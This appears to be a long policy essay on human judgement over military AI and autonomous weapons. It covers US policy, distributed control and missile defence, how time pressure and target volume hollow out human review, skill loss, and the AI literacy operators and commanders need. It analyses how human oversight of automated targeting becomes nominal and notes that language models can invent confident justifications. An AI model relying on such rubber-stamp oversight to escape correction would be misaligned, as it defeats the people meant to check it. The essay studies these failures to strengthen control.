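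The memorandum gives some idea of where a revision might go. Its aims include removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and ensuring that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

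Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately provoke such an incident so that an ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Horowitz was less worried about the update and trusted the armed forces to insist on weapons that work.

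The Pentagon has described the directive as stricter than it is. An unnamed official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack "without further intervention by an operator", and sets out how to get one approved. Perhaps the official only meant that a human switches the weapon on. The statement would rule out automatic missile defence, which the US Navy has used for decades, if "in the loop" had its usual meaning.

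As part of Hegseth's AI strategy, a January 2026 memorandum set the goal of an "AI-first" force. On January 9 Hegseth also ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These instructions concern adoption and contracts and do not themselves set how much human judgement is required. They still matter for that standard because, if suppliers cannot set their own limits, the only limits left are the law and the Pentagon's policies, and the Pentagon can rewrite its policies.

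Congress may narrow that freedom. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify some of what the phrase requires. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon. Current Pentagon policy relies heavily on testing, but Liang also reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which the Senate draft would make responsible for checking these systems, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

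### Judgement before the trigger

The idea that one person decides to attack at one moment describes modern warfare poorly, even with ordinary weapons. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made this point in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post that does not represent the organisation's policy. Ekelhof's research drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. The post follows an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain, with GPS-guided bombs.

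Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended bombs and an estimate of civilian harm. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander at headquarters have already approved the target. The pilot flies within range. Clouds hide the compound, so the pilot typically never sees it. The computer suggests when to release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs navigate to the coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or works out whether the strike is lawful.

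This pilot is uncomfortably close to the person in Roff and Moyes's second situation, who presses a fire button in response to a computer signal. Ekelhof thinks that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question. Control is distributed among the people who set the objective, develop and approve the target, estimate the harm, choose the bombs and impose restrictions. Some of them finish their work before anyone has picked a weapon. A rule that covered only the operator and the weapon would leave out most of these decisions. Ekelhof still thinks meaningful human control can be useful as a threshold for acceptable behaviour, if people apply it to the military organisation as a whole.

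The F-16 case supports a narrower conclusion than some defenders of autonomous weapons would like. The people at headquarters never touched the bomb, but they examined the particular compound it was meant for. When a commander sends a munition to look for tanks, the munition selects its target after headquarters has finished its work, and nobody there has examined that particular tank. Distributed control can cover this kind of attack only if the earlier decisions limit tightly enough what the munition could find.

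Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, published in 2025, traces human judgement back to the engineers. If they train a system on unrepresentative data, it may consistently misidentify targets, so the choice of data is already a decision about distinction. If lawyers join only after the engineers have finished, technical choices will already have settled some legal questions. Commanders then decide whether to use the system, and can limit it to an area, a period or a type of target. They need to understand its risks but don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of a bomb.

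Operators guide the system, watch it and stop it if necessary. The article describes them as essential but suggests that in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved. They get tired or overloaded, and the system may act too fast for them. If an armed force relied on operators to catch every mistake, it would give them the most responsibility even though they are the least able to meet it.

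### A destroyer in automatic mode

Suppose a destroyer is escorting tankers through a strait, and the enemy on shore has missiles that fly 5 metres above the water. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water, the curve of the earth hides a missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile then reaches the ship in roughly 90 seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 metres a second takes 35. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence, is effective to about a kilometre and a half, so it has about five seconds to stop the slower missile and two to stop the faster one.

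So the captain puts the defences in automatic mode. Nobody will approve the individual shots, but many people have already influenced what the ship fires at:

1. Engineers chose the signs of a threat, such as speed, height and a course towards the ship, and decided what the software does with an object that shows only some of them.
2. Testers chose the practice targets and the jamming, and so determined which mistakes came to light before the ship sailed.
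3. Lawyers reviewed the weapon. Officials found that it was exempt from senior review, because an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against equipment.
4. Political leaders sent the ship into a strait with airliners overhead, and approved the rules of engagement.
5. The fleet's staff warned airlines and told the ship where friendly aircraft would fly.
6. The crew set the firing rules for the day. On ships with the Aegis system, crews call these rules doctrine statements, as Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). A rule might exclude the sector from which the ship's own helicopter returns.
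7. The captain decided when to switch to automatic mode, and will decide when to switch back.
8. An operator is watching and can stop the firing, if there is time.

The safety of an airliner that strays off course depends mostly on the firing rules and the captain's timing. If the ship hits the airliner, investigators can work back through these decisions. Investigators did something similar after an exercise in June 1996, when the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target. Both airmen survived. The investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

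Missile defence suits the American case unusually well because few other things look like a missile skimming the waves, there are fewer people at sea than in a village, and the captain chooses when to switch on the automatic mode. Many supporters of binding rules, including Amoroso and Tamburrini, accept such defences anyway. Mako and Al-Thani warn that a rigid rule could force operators to work manually all the time, but only a badly drafted rule would do that. The example is a good argument against requiring approval for every shot, but it gives little reason to reject limits on where such weapons may be used and what they may target.

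### Tired people and accurate machines

Human judgement under fire can be poor. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Ramos's Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

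The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots might follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because machines do not get tired or frightened. If Arkin is right about some weapon, a rule requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths, including those of civilians. The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 fits this argument. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* believed that the airliner was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system showed it climbing. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died. But we cannot tell from the correct display whether Aegis would have fired on the airliner in automatic mode.

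Ramos argues instead that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the reports and flagging contradictions, but that a human should still decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos doubts that a system built on statistical patterns can tell which. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. This fits the American view that the standard should vary with the setting, but it fits a treaty with different rules for different settings equally well.

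Ramos also thinks that more data and computing power will not close the gap, but one firefight is not enough evidence for that, and machines keep getting better at interpreting scenes. Defenders of autonomy also lack good evidence. To show that a weapon is more accurate than soldiers, they would need error rates for both in the same conditions, against an enemy trying to fool them, and armed forces rarely publish such data. Even good figures from the open sea would be little help in predicting how accurate the weapon would be in a street.

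### Russia, China and rules that others ignore

American delegates also argue that fixed standards would slow the countries that keep them, while their adversaries fight without such limits. Russia and China endorse human control in general terms, but neither accepts a demanding version of it.

In its papers for the Geneva talks, Russia accepts that a human operator, or a higher-level control system, should be able to change how an autonomous weapon operates or shut it down. It adds that direct control is only one option. This leaves each state free to choose its own methods, as Russia insisted at the Review Conference.

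China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its 2022 working paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human control at any point in its task, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all these features to be unacceptable, hardly any weapon that an army would want to buy is unacceptable. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time and they comply with the law of war.

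The worry about rivals is reasonable where speed decides the fight, since a navy that had to approve every shot could lose to one that didn't. It applies much less to limits on targets, since a country can agree that machines may not target individual people and still keep its missile defence. Countries also keep some rules that their enemies break, because one side's violations do not release the other from the law of war. American choices also matter beyond American forces. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the Pentagon's own wording.

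### Whose judgement was it?

When so many people contribute to an attack, each may be able to blame someone else. The engineers met the specification, the testers ran the tests in their plan, the captain relied on the testers, and the operator had only five seconds. Sparrow worried about weapons whose behaviour nobody could foresee, but here many people each foresaw part of it, and perhaps none felt responsible for the whole.

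The reply is that people can share the work and still be responsible, if everyone knows who decides what. According to Just Security's article, armed forces must specify "where, when, and by whom judgment is exercised". In Ramos's case, snipers, gunners and radio intercepts had all contributed to the mistake, but Ramos had authorised the fire and immediately told the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility". A captain who leaves the defences in automatic mode under a busy air route is also responsible, whatever the engineers did.

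Directive 3000.09 does part of what this reply requires. It makes particular officials responsible for approving a new weapon, and it requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. It does not require a record of who judged what in each attack. The records in the Senate draft would help, although they would show how the machine chose a target more clearly than how carefully anyone checked it. Mako and Al-Thani, with the war in Gaza in mind, fear that the flexible standard could become a formality in a long war with many targets. They recommend minimum review procedures and stricter control of the riskiest functions, which would bring the American standard closer to the fixed rules it was meant to avoid.

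Distributed control also depends on people earlier in the chain doing their work. Ekelhof's pilot could reasonably bomb a compound hidden by clouds because others had studied it. If they had only clicked through a list of targets nominated by software, the pilot would be relying on a check that nobody had made.

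## The case that human approval is often not control

Sceptics expect that once software writes the list, human reviewers will just click through it. They disagree about whether a treaty on autonomous weapons is needed, but they all distrust the promise that a human will take the final decision. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, objects that Anthropic's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons seems to make the mere presence of a human the central safeguard. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", making the process look controlled without affecting its result.

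The argument that human approval is often not control combines several claims. The system sets the options, decisions come too fast for people to deliberate, and there are so many that review becomes routine. People lose the skills they would need to overrule the machine, and they feel that they share responsibility with it. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and fixing one problem may do nothing to fix the others.

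### Who writes the list

Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, discusses ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let ground vehicle crews find and engage targets three times as fast as by hand. The software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, but doesn't decide whether any of them is hostile. An army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank.

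Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that choosing from such a list amounts to control, because the crew can't tell how the software produced it. Researchers once trained a neural network to tell wolves from dogs, and it learned to detect snow instead, because the wolves in its training pictures were more often standing on snow. Its answers were correct as long as the dogs were pictured on grass. Someone checking those answers would have found few errors and come to trust the network.

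An extra soldier would also be someone the crew knew. An operator who gets a doubtful order from a commander has some idea of that commander's training and prejudices, and can judge when to push back. Operators could learn a program's weaknesses through long use, but suppliers keep updating the software, so what an operator has learned may not apply to the current version. Armies could reduce the problem by updating less often or by telling users what has changed, though some updates fix dangerous errors and shouldn't wait.

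Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied Fischer and Ravizza's account of control to whole systems of people and machines, while Schwarz applies it to the person at the screen. To have control, that person must know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and the process that leads to the decision must be their own. Schwarz doubts that anyone working with AI-enabled weapons can meet these conditions, but still values meaningful human control as a legal concept because it protects some minimum of human involvement.

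Marta Bo, a legal scholar, has likewise warned that decision support can "hamper" its users by shaping their choices. Heller (2025), a professor of international law, replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that "enable" would be the better word if the software helps soldiers to identify lawful targets more accurately. Heller thinks only evidence can settle which word fits. That seems right, but the two effects can occur together, because software can produce target lists that are usually accurate and still leave its users unable to notice when one is wrong.

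### Eighty-six seconds

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets in 24 hours and that someone must review each one. A single reviewer working nonstop would have 86 seconds per target, enough to read the summary and look at the picture. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target, enough to also check when the picture was taken, look for a second source and telephone the analyst who wrote the entry. The time available for each review therefore depends as much on staffing as on the software's speed.

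But armies often buy such software so that they need fewer people. At the thousand decisions an hour that American army leaders hoped for, spending 29 minutes on each target would take about 480 reviewers on duty at once. Extra reviewers also don't give more time to a commander who must personally approve every strike. That commander still has 86 seconds per target and has to rely on what the reviewers wrote. The Cove asks what standard should apply to a commander who has less than 90 seconds and a recommendation written by AI. Published Australian doctrine does not yet include such a standard.

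Speed matters because people reason differently when in a hurry. Schwarz follows Noel Sharkey in distinguishing deliberative reasoning, which is slow and takes effort, from the automatic reasoning people use for everyday routines. Automatic reasoning plays down doubt, fits scraps of information into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. These habits are harmless in routine tasks, but a reviewer who reasons this way is likely to miss a detail that doesn't fit.

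Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, defend what engineers call friction, the delays that software is supposed to remove. They argue that people use these delays to verify, to doubt and to make legal assessments. They also warn that if most commanders come to approve targets in 90 seconds, that pace may start to look reasonable by the legal standard, and the precautions that count as "feasible" will shrink to those that fit into that time.

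Some defenders of AI targeting deny that approvals are so quick. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a persistent misunderstanding that humans have left the loop or approve strikes in seconds. The average time per target can't settle this, because it hides the differences between targets. A headquarters building may have been studied for weeks before the war began, while a moving launcher gets a minute.

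### A thousand nominations

Volume could weaken review even if every reviewer had plenty of time. Someone who has approved three hundred sound targets in a row will expect the next one to be sound. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) draws on the social psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. One of his answers was routinization, or organising the work into steps so mechanical that nobody has occasion to ask whether it is right. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), by Neil Renic and Schwarz, draws on the history of systematic killing to argue that autonomous weapons bring back the same moral problems.

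The comparison with massacres has limits. The organisers of a massacre want the victims dead, whereas a targeting officer normally wants to find mistakes. Routine can also help people find them, which is why pilots use checklists. The important measure is how many mistakes a reviewer still catches after hours of the same work.

In a second illustration, also with invented numbers, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. In the last two rows of the table, the reviewer catches some of these errors but also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct targets.

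| What the reviewer does | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects 5% of all targets at random | 95 | 855 | 10% |
| Catches a tenth of the errors | 90 | 855 | about 9.5% |
| Catches half the errors | 50 | 855 | about 5.5% |

The reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors barely improves on chance. Turning down 55 targets makes this person seem fairly strict, but 45 of those refusals were mistakes. The number of refusals is therefore very weak evidence that an army has real control. The army would need to know how many of the approved targets were wrong, and it often can't find that out unless someone looks closely after the strike.

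Better software can matter more than a better reviewer. If only 50 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, even the reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors would approve a list with about 4.7 percent wrong targets, a lower share than the careful reviewer's in the table. But if the army used the better software to nominate 2,000 targets, that reviewer would again approve 90 wrong ones, leading to as many wrong strikes as before even though the software's error rate had halved.

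Commanders face pressure to use software in this way. RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Noah Sylvia, a specialist at the British defence think tank, as saying that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the military habit of reasoning by numbers to the Vietnam War. It warns that relying too heavily on computer models could displace the judgement of context that a proportionality decision needs.

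### Skills that fade

The best evidence for loss of skill comes from aviation. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot could not work without the readings, so the pilots had to take over. One of them pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. The stall warning made things worse, because it stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

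Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the two junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring systems than flying by hand. Research on pilots has found that skills decline when automation takes over, and that people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last moment. Elish adds that automation has made flying much safer overall. Some loss of skill can therefore be worth accepting, as long as nobody is relying on that skill as the backup in an emergency.

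An army that keeps humans in the loop is counting on them to overrule the software when it is wrong. To do that, an analyst has to be able to read drone footage without the boxes the software draws on it. Analysts who learned the job by checking those boxes may never have acquired this skill. Armies could make them practise without the software, though this would use up some of the working hours it was supposed to save.

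Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, found a similar shift in weapons that the American argument treats as a success. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied in detail four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. As machines took over more tasks, the operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it, and ended up with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They have little to do until something goes wrong, when they must understand a complicated system within seconds. Because Bode and Watts chose failures for close study, we can't tell from their work how often operators prevent a disaster. But the failures did follow a pattern, and they conclude that strict training is necessary but cannot solve the problem alone.

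Schwarz fears that people will also lose moral skills, because someone who chooses among recommendations all day may stop feeling how serious a decision to kill is. There is much less evidence for this than for the loss of practical skills, such as recovering from a stall, which instructors can test in pilots. There is no agreed test for whether an officer still finds killing troubling.

### The moral crumple zone

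Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash, whereas blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology.

After the Air France crash, American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. This one had met that standard, so officially only the pilots could have failed.

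Elish does not claim that operators in such cases are innocent. The pilots made a fatal mistake, and so did the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, who switched off the pumps cooling the reactor. But their control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and managers had put up with a clogging filter for weeks. The press correctly blamed the machine in the case of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy device of the 1980s that gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and investigators had already traced the fault to the software by the time the story came out. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, public accidents in which the operator could see that something was wrong but had little power to fix it.

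An officer who approves targets with too little time to check them is in a similar position. Before the strike, the officer may feel that responsibility is shared with the system. Schwarz cites a 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen, which found that military personnel attribute something like a mind to autonomous weapons. One thesis is not much evidence, but the finding is plausible, since people also talk about chess programs as if they wanted to win. After a bad strike, responsibility falls on the officer, because the approval is recorded under the officer's name.

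In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini use the term "accountability attractor" for the person whom investigators can hold responsible. From the outside, this role looks the same as a moral crumple zone, but the two differ in whether the person had the knowledge, time and authority to refuse.

Military secrecy can also have the opposite effect, where nobody takes the blame. An American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and the Pentagon punished no one. Elish's cases are civilian, and reporters and accident investigators could find out who had been at the controls.

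### Mindful human control

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) proposes changing the standard from meaningful to mindful human control. Holland Michel argues that an army can have everything meaningful control seems to require, including an off switch and a responsible chain of command, without obliging anyone to use it. Under mindful control, the user would have to be present, undistracted and deliberating. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has made a similar proposal, called "meaningful human deliberation".

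The new standard would apply to all military AI, including the decision support systems that the Geneva talks do not cover. Users would have to keep checking whether they were too tired to decide or lacked the information they needed. The software might not accept an approval until the user had checked other sources for civilians near the target. Decisions would also have to slow down, since Holland Michel thinks it is "impossible to rush a mindful act". After a bad strike, investigators would ask whether the user had paid attention and whether they had blindly trusted or dismissed the AI.

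This standard addresses haste and routine more directly than most proposals do. It helps less when the software has missed something, because even an attentive commander sees only the barns the software has marked with boxes. Holland Michel says the standard can be measured but doesn't say how, and attention is harder to observe than whether a weapon has an off switch. Investigators could check how long a file stayed open, but reviewers who knew this could leave it open without reading it. A crew with five seconds to stop a missile can't deliberate, so the standard would need an exception for missile defence or would have to count the thought that went into choosing the settings.

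It could also make the moral crumple zone worse. An inquiry that examines only whether the user was mindful will tend to blame the user. A fair inquiry would also examine whether headquarters had given that person 86 seconds or 29 minutes.

### Would people do better alone?

People approved bad targets by routine long before AI. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, says there have always been bad intelligence officers who never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Woodcock and Dorsey attribute the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, partly to records that people had failed to update.

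Heller makes this point against Schwarz, Renic and Bo. Soldiers have biases that training can't fully remove, and algorithm aversion can lead them to reject good advice. In the second illustration, the reviewer rejects 45 sound targets, one of which might be a rocket launcher that fires again the next day. Heller concludes that we want humans in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapon. But how far a system deserves trust can change from one target to the next, so whether we want a human in the loop can change too.

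Heller also complains that no evidence could refute these critics' view. That may be true of the belief that war between humans is always more humane, but the claim that human approval is often nominal can be tested. An army could insert known errors into a reviewer's queue during exercises and count how many the reviewer catches, much as airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners.

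A reviewer who almost never refuses can still make a difference. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on as an attack. He was right, and may have prevented a nuclear war. But Petrov was dealing with a single alarming event, which is much easier to doubt than the nine-hundredth routine target of the day. Keating compares this with a more recent case, reported by CNN in September 2026. During the war with Iran, an analyst using AI wrote a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces were preparing to board the ship, and planes were already in the air, when someone caught the error just in time. The public doesn't know how it was caught.

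Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees with the sceptics that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, but does not conclude that armies should use less AI. Kahn would rely instead on testing, training, doctrine and better design. When an F/A-18 fighter takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, the US Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably than they do and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still watch closely and remain responsible. Relying on the computer works here because catapult launches are very alike and the navy can see at once whether one has gone well. Military targets differ far more, and the choice of a wrong target may go unnoticed for months.

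### Bans, slower decisions or fewer targets

Sceptics who agree about the problem propose different remedies. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) calls for bans similar to those the Red Cross proposes. Bode and Watts want a treaty requiring that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation and be able to question the machine's choice. A ban on autonomous weapons would not by itself affect an officer who approves a list produced by software, because that officer already provides the human involvement the ban would require. It might even encourage armies to keep a person at the end of an otherwise automatic process.

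Others would change how decisions are made. Woodcock and Dorsey defend slower work but propose no limit on the number of targets. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that present methods of oversight cannot work at machine speed and that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must stay human. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still split an alliance or lose the help of local people, and no fixed rule settles whether it is worth it. Bode would have armies map where machines are taking over decisions, write guidelines and train people accordingly, and worry more about software that nominates targets than about software that sorts data.

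Schwarz has become wary of remedies like these. *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026) argues that work on "responsible AI" concentrates on making systems comply with the law, and that a lawful act is not always ethical. Schwarz would rather ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future. Better review can't settle that question, because an army could check every target carefully and still be fighting a war it should have avoided.

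The most direct response to the arithmetic would be to limit how many targets an army can approve. If an army required half an hour of review per target and kept ten reviewers on duty around the clock, it could approve at most 480 targets a day. To strike more, it would need more reviewers. Defence against incoming missiles would need an exemption. The rule would not guarantee that reviewers thought about each target, but an auditor could use the system's records to check that they had spent the required time.

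An enemy could not check compliance with a rule about how many minutes an officer spends looking at a screen, and would have no reason to open its own records in return. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, shares the American worry about rivals and supports such limits only alongside international commitments that others can verify. That condition would be hard to meet for a rule about viewing time.

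## The case for AI literacy among operators and commanders

A reviewer who does not know what kinds of mistake the software makes can approve bad targets even with half an hour to check each one. Advocates of AI literacy start from this problem. They accept much of what sceptics say about approvals that give humans no control, but they blame part of the problem on reviewers' ignorance, which armies can reduce.

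A person supervising a system must step in when it is wrong. Nobody can recheck everything it produces, since that would take as long as doing the work by hand, so the supervisor has to know when it is likely to be wrong. That depends on its training data, its testing, and how closely current conditions resemble the test conditions. The screen rarely shows any of this, and a box around a grain trailer looks the same as a box around a rocket launcher. So the people who use the system, authorise it or answer for its results all need some of this knowledge beforehand, as do the politicians who fund these systems and set the rules for them.

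*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes how unfamiliar conditions cause AI models to make errors. A model trained to identify flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might not identify them in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Users cannot always tell that performance has dropped. The paper's title refers to King Croesus, who lost his own empire after he took an oracle's prediction that he would destroy a great empire as encouragement to attack Persia.

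### What an operator must know

A system built to detect launchers can raise a false alarm by marking a grain trailer, or it can miss a launcher. False alarms are easier to catch because the system draws a box on the screen that the operator can check. A miss leaves no mark, so an operator who checks only the boxes will never find it. Operators should also know what the system confused with launchers in testing, so that they look twice at long trailers.

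Operators also need to recognise conditions that are unfamiliar to the system. The season may have changed since the engineers collected the training images, or the enemy may have started covering its trucks with straw. Warning signs can include labels that flicker from one frame to the next, or a jump in the number of detections when nothing else suggests that the enemy has moved. But a system can also be consistently wrong without showing any warning signs, so someone has to tell operators which conditions the testers covered.

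Many systems attach a confidence score to each detection. A reading of "launcher, 0.92" means a 92 percent chance of a launcher only if engineers have checked such scores against the truth and found that about 92 of every 100 objects with this score were launchers. Even then, it holds only in conditions like those of the check. A detector that was not trained on combine harvesters may give one a high score as a launcher, because that is the closest label it has. Even a reliable score applies only to the label and gives no information about other things a commander may need to know, such as who is in a nearby farmhouse.

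Language models require a different kind of caution because, CSET warns, they can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it. An operator who asks such a model why it recommended a target may get a persuasive answer that has little to do with how the model produced the recommendation.

Operators must also know how to override the system, including how to remove a label, whom to tell, and how to stop a nomination that has already gone to the next desk. They should record their reasons. Otherwise the same barn may be nominated again the next day, and another operator will have to start from scratch.

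### One detector in three places

Two measures of how well a detector works are recall, the share of real launchers that it marks, and precision, the share of its marks that are real launchers. A detector that marked every vehicle would have perfect recall but, in most places, very low precision.

Suppose a detector marks 90 percent of launchers and mistakenly marks 5 percent of other vehicles. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when 2,000 vehicles pass the detector's camera in each of three places.

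| | Trial ground | Road near the front | Farm district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers among the 2,000 vehicles | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Launchers marked | 900 | 180 | 18 |
| Launchers missed | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Other vehicles marked by mistake | 50 | 90 | 99 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 67% | 15% |

The detector is the same in all three places, but its precision falls because there are fewer launchers to find and more harmless vehicles to mistake for them. In the farm district, 99 of the 117 vehicles it marks are harmless. An officer who remembered the 95 percent from the trial would expect about six mistakes.

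The calculation works for any mix of vehicles. In the farm district, recall multiplied by the share of vehicles that are launchers is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The false-alarm rate multiplied by the share that are not launchers is 0.05 × 0.99, or 0.0495. Precision is the first result divided by the sum of the two, which is about 15 percent in this district.

A briefing that gave only accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector gets right, would hide the problem and report an improvement, from 92.5 percent on the trial ground to about 95 percent in the farm district. A detector that never marked anything would be 99 percent accurate in the farm district. Results in a real deployment would probably be worse than those in the table, because trees, dust and camouflage could also lower recall and raise the false-alarm rate.

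### What a commander must know

Commanders need to be able to read a test report, though they don't need to write code. They should be able to find out how many of the vehicles in the test were real targets, whether anyone tried to hide them, and which version of the software the testers used. An accuracy figure of 95 percent means very little without the number of real targets.

Commanders should also ask where the data came from. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated their counts of enemy dead to please their superiors. Only 2 percent of American commanders later called the body count an effective measure of success. Software trained on those reports would have learned the exaggeration.

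The commander then has to decide which errors to accept. Engineers can usually set a detector to mark only objects above a chosen score. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent but also lowers recall from 90 to 60 percent. In the farm district, the detector would now mark 12 launchers and about 10 harmless vehicles, and miss 8 launchers instead of 2. Precision would rise to about 55 percent. If a drone takes a closer look at each marked object, the looser setting may be better, since it finds six more launchers in exchange for some extra flying time. If a mark leads straight to a strike, both settings are far too inaccurate. Engineers can't make this choice for the commander, because it requires weighing the risk of rocket attacks on the depot against the risk of killing farmers.

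The commander can use the same figures to decide how much to delegate. He or she might let software rank detections on the road near the front, but require a second source for every mark in the farm district. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use a system, and prepare units to change its settings as conditions or the tolerance for risk change. It also recommends that operators in lethal operations pass an examination and that units renew their certification regularly. A "responsible AI officer" in each unit would spread knowledge about AI, report mishaps, and record the system's flaws and the users' mistakes.

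Commanders should also decide in advance when to withdraw a system, since a unit in the middle of a battle will be reluctant to give it up. A commander might suspend the detector after every software update until someone has retested it, or whenever analysts reject more than an agreed share of its marks. Withdrawing a system works only if the unit can manage without it. In *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, Reid (2026) wants commanders to draw a "competence line" between tasks for machines, tasks for people and machines together, and tasks soldiers must be able to do unaided, and then to train and assess soldiers on that basis.

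Hillner sets a lower standard in the US Army's *Commander and Staff Guide to Data Literacy*, and expects officers who use Maven on a corps staff to have "a cursory understanding" of how such systems function. Generals mostly receive what a data-literate staff produces. The guide does tell commanders and staffs to question the sources, quality and biases of their data, though the guide's list of ten principles came from an Army chatbot, CamoGPT. An officer with a cursory understanding could easily miss the difference between 95 percent on the trial ground and 15 percent in the farm district.

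### What armed forces have promised and what they teach

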